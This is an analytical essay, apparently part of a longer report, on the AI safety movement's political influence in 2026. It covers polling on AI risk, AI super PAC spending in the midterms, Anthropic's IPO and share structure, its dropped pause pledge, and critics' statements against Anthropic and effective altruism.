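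The blogger Venkatesh Rao is a more informative critic, because he had friends in the movement and had mostly kept his disagreements to himself for almost 20 years. In *EA Safety* (Rao, 2026), he described a "formation" that included EA, the rationalist community, AI safety groups and parts of the industry. He thought its aims were mostly good and its members honest, but he objected that they combined a very abstract style of moral reasoning with a strong drive to act on it. In his view, they might revise an estimate from 80% to 60%, but they rarely doubted the assumptions behind it, such as which futures matter or who is entitled to set priorities. He could ignore this when they were a group of bloggers, but he decided that their power needed checks once they were shaping the future of AI.

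The power itself worried Rao, so his essay is evidence of a legitimacy cost with at least one knowledgeable outsider. He published it on September 17, in the middle of the administration's campaign. The campaign may have influenced him, but he gave his own reasons.

On balance, the fight over regulation best explains why and when officials attacked, while the field's networks help explain whom they attacked and what they said. The memo's author could describe a "knot" only because the field had a few dominant donors and a family connection between its largest funder and Anthropic. Without those networks, officials could still have based attacks on "woke AI", China and the stock market, so the networks probably made the attacks more persuasive but didn't cause most of them.

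### Lost access and public trust

Anthropic lost access to the Trump administration. Some months before the September campaign, Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and the president, and White House officials advised against it. One official told Curi and Caputo that "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump. The company also lost military business.

These losses were mostly confined to one company and one administration. Members of both parties introduced AI bills in July, and Horizon kept its access under Trump. The next president could reverse the decisions against Anthropic. The official's remark about Amodei's personality had little to do with how safety groups sought influence.

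There is no sign that the campaign persuaded most Americans that the danger was a hoax. During the campaign, a *Politico* poll found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity (Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026)). Two weeks later, a Quinnipiac poll found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% did not (Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). In an October survey reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), people in both parties were worried about AI's effect on jobs, and few trusted either party to manage it.

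These polls don't show that people had thought hard about extinction or agreed with AI safety groups. Before the Hugging Face incident, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but that only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues. If wealthy donors had spent $1 billion on propaganda, as Sacks claimed, they had not made AI a priority for most voters. The 27% isn't directly comparable with *Politico*'s 63%, because a person can see a moderate risk of something and still think it unlikely.

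The public's demands were also more moderate than either side's slogans. Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*. In Quinnipiac's survey, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Respondents worried more about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%), the danger that the field's founders had emphasized. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, majorities across the political spectrum said that the government had done too little about AI.

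The pollsters asked about the technology, the government and the companies, but not about trust in AI safety organizations. The closest measure comes from Quinnipiac's poll, in which 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Those leaders include Amodei as well as the executives he presents himself as an alternative to, so most Americans shared his fear of AI without trusting people in his position.

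Quinnipiac also asked in March and late September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% expected more harm, little changed from March, even though the Hugging Face break-in, the slowdown letter and the administration's campaign all came between the two polls.

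## Campaign money in the 2026 US elections

In September 2026, while the Trump administration was attacking AI safety groups, those groups and the AI industry were spending heavily on the November congressional elections. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counted $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs that wanted stricter AI rules spent $44.4 million, and those that wanted lighter rules spent $27.9 million. In 2022, the AI safety field's best-known attempt at electoral politics was Carrick Flynn's losing campaign in Oregon, backed by Sam Bankman-Fried's money.

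### The two networks

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The network has one super PAC for Democrats, one for Republicans, and a nonprofit called Build American AI. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

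Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First a few months later to oppose it. They run a nonprofit, Public First Action, which is tied to three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and Public First for both. The network wants AI companies to disclose more about their models, and it opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes something stronger.

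Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that doesn't have to publish its donors' names. Campaigning can't be its main activity, which people usually take to mean less than half of its spending. Super PACs have to name their donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to the super PAC Jobs and Democracy, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Voters could see that the money came from Public First Action, but not who had given it to the nonprofit.

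Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million in the previous ten days (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). Anthropic had given $20 million of the total. Most of the rest came from donors who remain unknown, which is awkward for a group that campaigns for transparency.

Each side said it was responding to the other. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who heads a technology trade group, doubted that investors would have created Leading the Future if Anthropic hadn't been promoting state AI laws. If he is right, Leading the Future was a counter-mobilization, but mostly against the laws themselves, and Anthropic could have provoked it even by promoting them more modestly.

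Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in New York's effective altruism community, started making political donations after he saw how much Leading the Future was raising. He told Curi (2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*) that he didn't want fear of a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" to silence politicians. He gave to candidates of both parties.

### Anthropic's gifts and their conditions

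Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million in two payments, neither of which could be used for election campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive and employees also gave their own money, which could be spent on campaigns.

| Date in 2026 | Gift | Amount | Could it pay for campaigns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 12 | Anthropic to Public First Action | $20 million | No, but Anthropic didn't say so until April |
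| From April | Employees to AnthroPAC, the company's own committee | Up to $5,000 each per year | Yes |
| May | Dario Amodei to the Public First super PAC | $1 million | Yes |
| July 21 | Anthropic to Public First Action | $20 million | No |

In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it did not "want to sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" went to groups opposing AI safeguards. It described Public First Action's work as public education and policy, but did not say the money couldn't be spent on elections. Reporters assumed the money would help candidates. Bloomberg Government, for example, ran the headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) that day.

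Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* made the restriction public two months later. Anthropic disclosed it only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law barring government contractors from making political contributions. When Anthropic (2026) announced the July gift, it stated the restriction itself and extended it to state and local races. By October, The Intercept was reporting the restriction as a known fact.

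Even under the condition, Public First ran an advertisement saying that New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asking viewers to call him about AI safeguards. The advertisement didn't tell anyone how to vote, so it could count as education.

A gift restricted to non-campaign uses can also let a nonprofit spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Consider a hypothetical nonprofit that has $40 million in unrestricted donations and must keep campaign spending below half of its total spending. It can spend just under $20 million on campaigns. If a company then gives it $40 million solely for education, its total rises to $80 million, and it can spend nearly all of the original $40 million on campaigns.

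Anthropic and Public First Action left the mistaken impression uncorrected for two months. Transformer said this had probably helped Public First, because politicians who believed it had a rich company's backing would be less afraid of Leading the Future. It said the network might be "less a competitive counterweight than a paper tiger". Anthropic had disclosed the gift but not the condition that determined how it could be used. No legislator has publicly complained of being misled, so any loss of trust was probably small.

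Anthropic's staff gave separately, supplying much of the $3.4 million that the Public First super PAC raised in the second quarter. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, gave $250,000 to a Republican super PAC for Senate races. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, noted that Brown had not given to Republicans before and that the change coincided with Anthropic's attempts to win over the Trump administration.

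### The primary in New York's 12th District

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, ran in the June Democratic primary for the retiring Jerry Nadler's Manhattan seat. He had written the RAISE Act, one of the first state AI safety laws, which Governor Kathy Hochul weakened considerably before signing. In February, Bores published an eight-point plan to restore the act's original requirements for safety reports and independent testing and apply them nationally. It also called for talks with China and a way to shut AI down if its development turned catastrophic, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*.

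Leading the Future made Bores its main target, spending more than $1 million against him between November 2025 and mid-February. It attacked him for having worked at Palantir, although Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of its donors. Bores said he had quit over the company's contracts with US immigration enforcement. Reporters found that he had mentioned burnout and travel when he left, and that he had kept a little Palantir stock until January 2026. He sold it for no more than $2,500 and gave the money to immigrant rights groups.

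His supporters were also open to attack. In February, three quarters of his campaign donations were coming from outside New York, many of them from wealthy AI safety advocates. The super PAC Dream NYC was advertising for him, and at the end of 2025 its only donor was Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee. The PAC soon faced questions about whether it was illegally coordinating with the campaign. Public First then spent far more than either.

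On June 23, Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, by 35.0% to 39.1%, or about 5,000 votes. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, came a distant third. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that he also promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers.

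Lasher could treat the two camps as equivalent because both sides of the fight over Bores had received AI money and he had not. Bores wanted to run against AI billionaires, but AI company employees were helping pay for his advertisements. Lasher had a wealthy backer too. A super PAC supported by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

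Press reports gave very different figures for the AI money. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) used federal records for the two main networks, while Rogelberg included smaller committees on Bores's side. The Information gave one combined total for all groups connected to AI.

| Source | For Bores | Against Bores | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOTUS | about $13 million | about $8 million | The two networks, on primary night |
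| Stan | about $15 million | over $8.1 million | The two networks, reported in November |
| Sledge | $21.3 million for both sides together | | The two networks, from federal records |
| Rogelberg | $19 million | $8 million | All pro-safety super PACs, and Leading the Future |
| The Information | nearly $30 million for both sides together | | All AI-affiliated groups |

By any of these counts, more AI money supported Bores than opposed him. The margin implies that he received roughly 43,000 votes, so $19 million in outside support comes to more than $400 per vote.

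### What the money did for Bores

Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the nonprofits that OpenAI had subpoenaed, argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Leading the Future's attacks had helped Bores. He said Bores had been polling in single digits before the network got involved, and that the backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. This would explain why Leading the Future didn't celebrate his defeat. But the attacks had also drawn in the money supporting Bores, and $19 million in friendly advertising could have raised his support without any backlash.

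Safety money may also have hurt Bores. It let Lasher group both AI camps together in one sentence, and The Information suggested that voters could add AI money in elections to their worries about the technology. But neither shows that the money lost Bores any votes. A survey asking Lasher's voters whether they knew who was paying for Bores's advertisements, and whether they cared, would help. Without one, the best evidence is that Bores finished second, four points behind, in a race Lasher was expected to win, which doesn't suggest that the money did him great damage.

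Kovacevich thought the money had bought little for either side in the race itself. Leading the Future had stopped Bores, but the winner promised similar rules, and Public First had failed to elect the champion it wanted to boast about. He also pointed out that both networks were addressing other politicians. Leading the Future was warning them that anyone who pushed for regulation without the industry's input would become a target, and Public First was promising to defend them.

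Carson called the result a "tactical defeat". A week later, announcing the surge in donations, he promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". In February, Transformer had predicted that other Democrats would become more afraid of AI regulation if Bores lost. Instead, several Democrats campaigned against the AI industry in the autumn, and by October even Leading the Future was spending less than its opponents had expected. On the day Bores lost, Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, won his race for the State Senate.

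How much of this courage came from Public First's promise is unclear, because politicians could also see from polls that AI was unpopular. Lasher had backed the RAISE Act and a data center moratorium without help from Public First. Leading the Future hadn't attacked him, though, so his victory doesn't show how a supporter of AI rules would do if attacked and undefended.

The race was also too unusual to be a good guide to others. It took place in one of the country's wealthiest districts. The governor, the retiring congressman and Bloomberg all supported Lasher, and a member of the Kennedy family was on the ballot. There was also AI money on both sides at once, so nobody can observe what either side's spending would have done alone.

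### The November results

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, then became much more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Brockman cancelled a second $25 million gift to Leading the Future, partly because OpenAI's employees revolted. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

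Published totals for the whole election again depend on what they include. Gage's $72.3 million covers spending that AI-focused super PACs had reported to the Federal Election Commission by November 6. Stan cites a tracker that put AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) combines AI with cryptocurrency, which accounted for about $170 million of the total. Curi's figure for the safety side, $48 million by mid-October, includes donations from individuals as well as groups.

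Leading the Future lost all three general-election races that Gage counted as competitive. The most expensive was the Senate race in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most of the network's other candidates won, but in safe seats. It ended the election with just over $20 million unspent.

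Public First had a more mixed record. Gage lists nine of its general-election candidates, five of whom won. That rate looks low because other political committees inflate theirs by backing favourites. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, examined a claim by Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency super PAC, that it had backed winners in 92% of its races. Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, or 56%. Public First had also taken more chances than Leading the Future in the March primaries. According to Transformer, all three of Public First's Texas candidates went to run-offs, while Leading the Future supported two Texas Republicans who won outright.

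Candidates' party explains more of Public First's results than whether their seats were safe. Gage names four winning Democrats, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047. His San Francisco seat was safe for his party, although The Information had expected him to face a competitive general election. Of the five Republicans she names, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won, and Fairshake had spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent. In one Florida district, Scott Singer, the Republican Public First supported, lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future supported.

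Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so picking candidates from both parties at random would have produced roughly the same pattern of wins and losses. The money may still have mattered in a close race, but the totals can't show whether it did.

Two newer groups focused on defeating candidates close to the AI industry. Technology workers and teachers' unions funded Guardrails Alliance, and veterans of Democratic campaigns ran Tomorrow Together. Gage reports that all 11 of their general-election targets lost, but the list counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, and nine of the ten people on it were Republicans running in a terrible year for their party.

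The exception was Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. Guardrails Alliance lost some goodwill among potential allies by including him. The Congressional Hispanic Caucus's political committee, which had also protested against the money for Flynn in 2022, defended Gomez as a supporter of AI safeguards. Other Democrats warned that opposing members of their party could help elect Republicans less willing to regulate AI. These critics agreed with the group's aims but objected to its methods, so the group lost some legitimacy, though apparently not much.

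The safety side also risked becoming identified with one party. Public First had tried to avoid this by supporting Republicans, but *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) found that AI-sceptic groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. The experiment on *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden suggests that Republicans who noticed would trust these groups less, and any bill would need President Trump's signature.

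### How much voters cared about AI

Americans disliked AI, but it was a low priority for them as voters, at least until the autumn. In an NBC News poll in March, 57% of voters thought its risks outweighed its benefits. When Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th in importance, though it had risen faster than any other.

In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% of voters counted AI and data centers among the major or crucial influences on their choice. Respondents could call several issues major, and *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that higher percentages named government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. The Center for AI Safety, which publishes the newsletter, had reason to claim a bigger role for AI, but Hiscott and Hendrycks called AI's effect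 on the congressional results unclear.

The clearest votes were on data centers, where the industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. People can oppose a data center over its electricity use or noise without ever having thought about AI escaping human control, so these results are weak evidence about support for the safety movement's main concern. The exit poll also grouped AI with data centers, and it had no question about who had paid for the advertising.

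Whatever voters meant, legislators may draw their own conclusions from the election. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote that this was not "the AI election", but that members of Congress would now be less afraid of the industry's money. Carson said, "We showed our might." Hashim expected Congress to pass a strong AI law in early 2027, with mandatory testing of the most powerful models.

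Guardrails Alliance said it aimed to make AI money "politically toxic". If it succeeds, Public First could suffer too, since much of the disclosed money in its super PACs comes from people who work at AI companies. Lasher had already refused to distinguish between the two kinds of AI money.

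## Anthropic's wealth and the independence of the safety movement

Anthropic's staff, who had given money to the safety side in the 2026 elections, were about to become far richer when the company held its initial public offering (IPO) on November 19. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that it was the largest IPO on record, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Some of the safety movement's biggest donors had helped start Anthropic. Money from Anthropic could now fund a large part of the movement's work, including that of people who wanted the company stopped.

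### Anthropic's case for building what it fears

Anthropic believes it may be building one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and calls its decision to go ahead a "calculated bet". It thinks that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-minded companies at the front than to leave the front to others. The forum commenter kouteiheika quoted the "calculated bet" passage in order to attack it.

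A leading company can test safety methods on the most capable models, which outside researchers usually can't examine closely. It can adopt a precaution, such as publishing a safety plan, and show rivals and legislators that the burden is bearable. Its executives also get access to political leaders. Dario Amodei was one of the chief executives who met Rishi Sunak in May 2023. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amodei stood with other AI executives at Trump's White House briefing on September 29, 2026, two weeks after Trump had called the danger a hoax.

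The bet fails if Anthropic is one of the reasons other AI companies are hurrying. Some critics in the movement think the company has sped up the race so much that its safety work cannot make up for it. The strategy also needs ever more money, because a company that falls behind loses the advantages that justified founding it. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round in 2021. By late 2026 it had roughly $900 billion in spending commitments, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due within a year, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

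### Who stands to gain, and what they fund

In March 2024, the FTX estate accepted a price for its Anthropic shares that valued the company at less than $20 billion. At the IPO, Anthropic was worth at least 75 times as much.

*Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* lists Jaan Tallinn, who led the first funding round, among the early investors who stood to gain. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, another first-round investor, have between them funded Encode, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Horizon, the Center for AI Safety and the publication Transformer. Moskovitz's stake, reportedly worth about $500 million in 2025, already belongs to his charity.

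The founders have pledged much more. Lichtenberg reported that each of the seven owns about 240 million Anthropic shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity in the company. At the offer price of $83, the pledged shares were worth about $112 billion. Anthropic also put about 5% of the company into its own Public Benefit Fund, a holding worth roughly $70 billion at the same price. Together these sums are close to the $200 billion the Gates Foundation plans to spend over two decades.

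It is unknown how much of this will reach AI safety groups. Torres, a longtime critic of effective altruism (EA), predicted in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) that the IPO would send many billions of dollars to the movement because Anthropic was "basically an EA organization". Amodei now denies any link to EA, although eNCA describes him as a key figure in its early days. The founders may also prefer to fund medicine or poverty relief. But even 1% of the pledged shares would be worth about $1.1 billion, roughly the total Nirit Weiss-Blatt had traced in funding for hundreds of groups working on existential risk from AI.

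The founders' pledges can create a conflict of interest even if the donors give no orders. A nonprofit that hopes for some of the money does better when Anthropic does well. The rise in Anthropic's shares to their November 20 close of $88.91 alone added about $8 billion to the value of the pledges. If the nonprofit campaigned successfully for a law that halted the most advanced training, it would probably reduce its own future income.

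### How recipients protect their independence

In September 2026, Crozier reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that Anthropic's allies were backing organizations that warn about AI. The investigation covered fellows of the Tarbell Center, which supports journalists who write about AI. Such backing creates a financial interest, but it doesn't show that the donors influenced what anyone wrote.

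The recipients' rules were mostly not designed for donors whose wealth comes from Anthropic. Horizon's ban on corporate money, for example, would rule out a cheque from Anthropic, but not one from a foundation or an employee whose wealth is in Anthropic shares. Because many of Horizon's donors are anonymous, outsiders can't tell how much of its money came from people with a stake in Anthropic.

Ian Hogarth and Dan Hendrycks went further by giving up shares that conflicted with their work. The IPO makes divesting easier for Anthropic's early investors, who will be able to sell on a public market once any restrictions on early sales expire. A foundation could sell its Anthropic stock before making more grants on AI policy. It would lose any later rise in the price, so selling would be fairly convincing evidence that it cared more about its independence than about further gains. Nonprofits could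 also publish what percentage of their income comes from people who own part of an AI company.

Some recipients have acted against their donors' apparent interests. Transformer depends mainly on Moskovitz's philanthropy, yet its questions led Anthropic to disclose the limits on its first gift to Public First Action. The Center for AI Safety also took Moskovitz's money and later organized the strongest public attack on Anthropic. But these are established organizations, and a junior researcher with a one-year grant might still keep quiet, as Carla Zoe Cremer said some were doing in 2021.

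### Who can remove whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's founders had no extra votes until 2026. That August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company was preparing special shares to protect them from outside shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the IPO, gave the details on October 26.

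| Who holds the shares | What they can do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T, one share) | Elect and remove four of the seven directors | No vote on other shareholder matters |
| The seven founders, through a joint company (Class F, one share) | Cast 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | Lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in the company for 90 days |
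| The public, and the founders as ordinary owners (Class A) | Cast the other 49.9% | Can't outvote the founders' share |
| Employees other than the founders (Class E) | Vote on a few specified matters | No claim on profits |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google (Class N) | Share in profits | No vote unless the law requires one |

The trust's four directors form a majority of the board, and a board can normally dismiss a chief executive, so in principle they could remove Amodei, as OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman. The trustees couldn't do it themselves, because Anthropic gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out. The founders also have to act together, because if most of them can't agree on how to vote their special share, its votes generally follow those of the Class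 A shareholders.

The trust's majority has also been weaker in practice. In early October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter then in force, listed one of the trust's four board seats as vacant. The trust had therefore chosen three of the sitting directors, and shareholders had chosen the other three, including Amodei and his sister Daniela. The chief executive could break a tie.

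Anthropic's founders may be able to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that they can do so if the employees join them. At OpenAI in 2023, employees had to threaten to resign before the directors gave way, whereas Anthropic's founders and staff would have a formal way to get the same result.

The trustees choose their own successors, for renewable one-year terms. They must give advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee, Zinner reported, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires such a committee to be independent, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust's power therefore helped Amodei join the committee, although the trust is meant to restrain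 the company's leaders.

The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was once a managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator popular with effective altruists. The other trustees are the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. Mowshowitz thought the group looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees like these make it harder to dismiss the trust as an arm of effective altruism, but they may be less able to tell when Anthropic's researchers are wrong about a danger.

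Anthropic defended the founders' votes by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Public shareholders would probably have pressed for profit, so someone who cares mainly about safety may well prefer founder control. The founders' pledges are good evidence that they aren't doing this to get rich. But the pledges give people who worry about the founders' power no reason to feel reassured, because each founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how the controlling vote is cast.

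### The promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to take stricter precautions as its models became more dangerous and to pause development if the precautions fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

Anthropic gave competition as its reason, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Mowshowitz found a similar position in the October filing. Anthropic was willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company without waiting for its rivals, but it would slow down only if the whole industry did. Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark had both signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July.

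Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, said Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she also criticized the policy for focusing on future catastrophes from the start and neglecting ordinary harms, such as chatbots' errors.

Anthropic's argument is reasonable, but the company could have made it just as well in 2023, because a promise to pause unilaterally matters only when rivals keep going. The main change was how much Anthropic stood to lose by pausing. By October, Mowshowitz wrote, Anthropic's core business plan was "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve AI, and the company claimed it would lose to its rivals without this. It would also owe tens of billions of dollars for computing even if it stopped training. If Anthropic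 no longer meant to keep the promise, withdrawing it was the honest thing to do, but anyone who trusted the company because of the promise now has reason to discount its other voluntary commitments.

Anthropic did keep to two other restrictions that same month, in its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. The $200 million contract at stake was only about 1% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but Anthropic also risked a government-wide ban. Its leaders were willing to risk losing government business for some principles, but they have not yet shown that they would accept falling behind in the AI race.

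### The Center for AI Safety's statement

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers wrote that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". They accused it of using its safety reputation to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and called on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

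Many of the signers came from the safety movement, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the researcher David Krueger, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which OpenAI had subpoenaed. Other signers included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, and Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism. More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

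The charge about self-improving AI is the best supported, because Anthropic told investors that this work was central to its business. The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is also accurate, though the signers wrote that it did so "quietly", and news outlets covered the February change at the time.

The lobbying charge is harder to assess. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center for AI Safety also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Anthropic got California's SB 1047 changed before giving it qualified support, but it endorsed SB 53 the following year. The Center's lobbying arm had sponsored SB 1047, so Hendrycks, the Center's director, knew about Anthropic's lobbying firsthand and may also have resented it.

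Some of the signers had interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, and now runs another AI company, while Hendrycks had advised xAI. The Center was also not fully open about its role. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), a press release, said the Center had "joined a rare coalition" in signing the statement. Six days later, the Center's newsletter described the statement as "led by" the Center. The evasion was minor, since the statement's website listed the Center's contact addresses, but a group accusing a company of misleading branding should have been more careful.

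The statement is unusually clear evidence of a legitimacy cost. Its introduction concedes that Anthropic's rivals are also racing towards superintelligence, but says that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and uses that reputation for commercial and political ends. The signers were therefore objecting to how Anthropic sought influence as well as to what it was building. Not all of them had trust to lose, though. Torres had considered EA dangerous for years, and Verdon never wanted a cautious AI company. Investors don't seem to have been troubled, since the shares rose above their offer price.

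In 2022, Scott Alexander anticipated the best reply to the statement when he warned that a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most harm to those that could be shamed. The Center organized more than 1,000 people against the company that talks most about safety, and a buyer who left Anthropic because of the statement might well go to a competitor with weaker precautions. The signers could answer that a company with a reputation for safety makes the whole race look more responsible than it is, which reduces the pressure for laws that would bind everyone.

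In 2025, the movement's main funder answered the broader suspicion about its motives by defending its grants as nonpartisan and saying that it also believed in AI's benefits.

### Williams's argument against the movement

The day after the statement, Connor Williams extended the criticism from Anthropic to effective altruism. Williams argued that the movement had become too close to AI companies and "too open to handing the future to AI", and that "humanists" should lead the opposition instead.

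Donors could deal with much of his first objection by selling their shares, but they would still hold the beliefs behind the second, about whether it might be acceptable, or even good, for AI systems to take over from people. Cremer and Luke Kemp had similarly argued in 2021 that the field's dominant school took the value of a high-technology future for granted. Hendrycks made a much stronger criticism in an essay called "Suicidal Compassion", published on the same website as Williams's article. He argued that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction in order to fill the cosmos with happy AIs. The *Washington Free Beacon* used the same phrase in its September headline.

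Williams is right that people who own Anthropic shares or hope to work there are badly placed to lead a campaign to stop it. But effective altruists disagree about this, and a few employers and donors don't speak for all of them. Ties to industry can also be useful. Paul Christiano, for example, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and said publicly that the industry was not on track to make the risk acceptable. Williams's humanists would also need money. A campaign without technology donors could rely on unions, churches or small gifts from the public, which might give it a better claim to speak for ordinary people, but it would start with much less money than the movement already has.

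### The opposite charge

Other critics accuse the same movement of trying to hold the industry back. Two months before the IPO, Shyam Sankar, an executive at the defence technology company Palantir, described EA as "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (2026). He said its adherents were trying to restrict Americans' access to AI, and compared them to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims a special right to decide the future for everyone else.

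Jacob Coxon's case shows how the same facts can support both charges. Coxon worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned in September 2026, saying that neither was "acting responsibly" and that the companies were "gambling with our lives", according to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) repeated press accounts that Coxon had left two months before his shares vested, but argued that Coxon had belonged to the movement before he joined either company and that its network had helped him time his exit for publicity. Goertzel saw an activist who had infiltrated the industry, while someone who agreed with Williams might see a believer in the dangers of AI who had helped two companies build it. If Goertzel is right, Coxon's resignation is weak evidence that Anthropic lost his trust,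 because he may never have had much, though giving up the shares would still have cost him a lot of money.

Both charges can be true of a movement with many members. Some effective altruists build models at Anthropic, while others stand outside its offices asking it to stop. Both can also be true of one person, since an investor in Anthropic may sincerely want strict rules for the whole industry. But the strongest versions of the charges conflict. If Anthropic's money controlled the movement, Soares, Elmore and the Center for AI Safety would hardly have attacked the company just before its IPO. And if the movement only wanted to destroy the industry, its donors would not have paid to start one of its largest companies.

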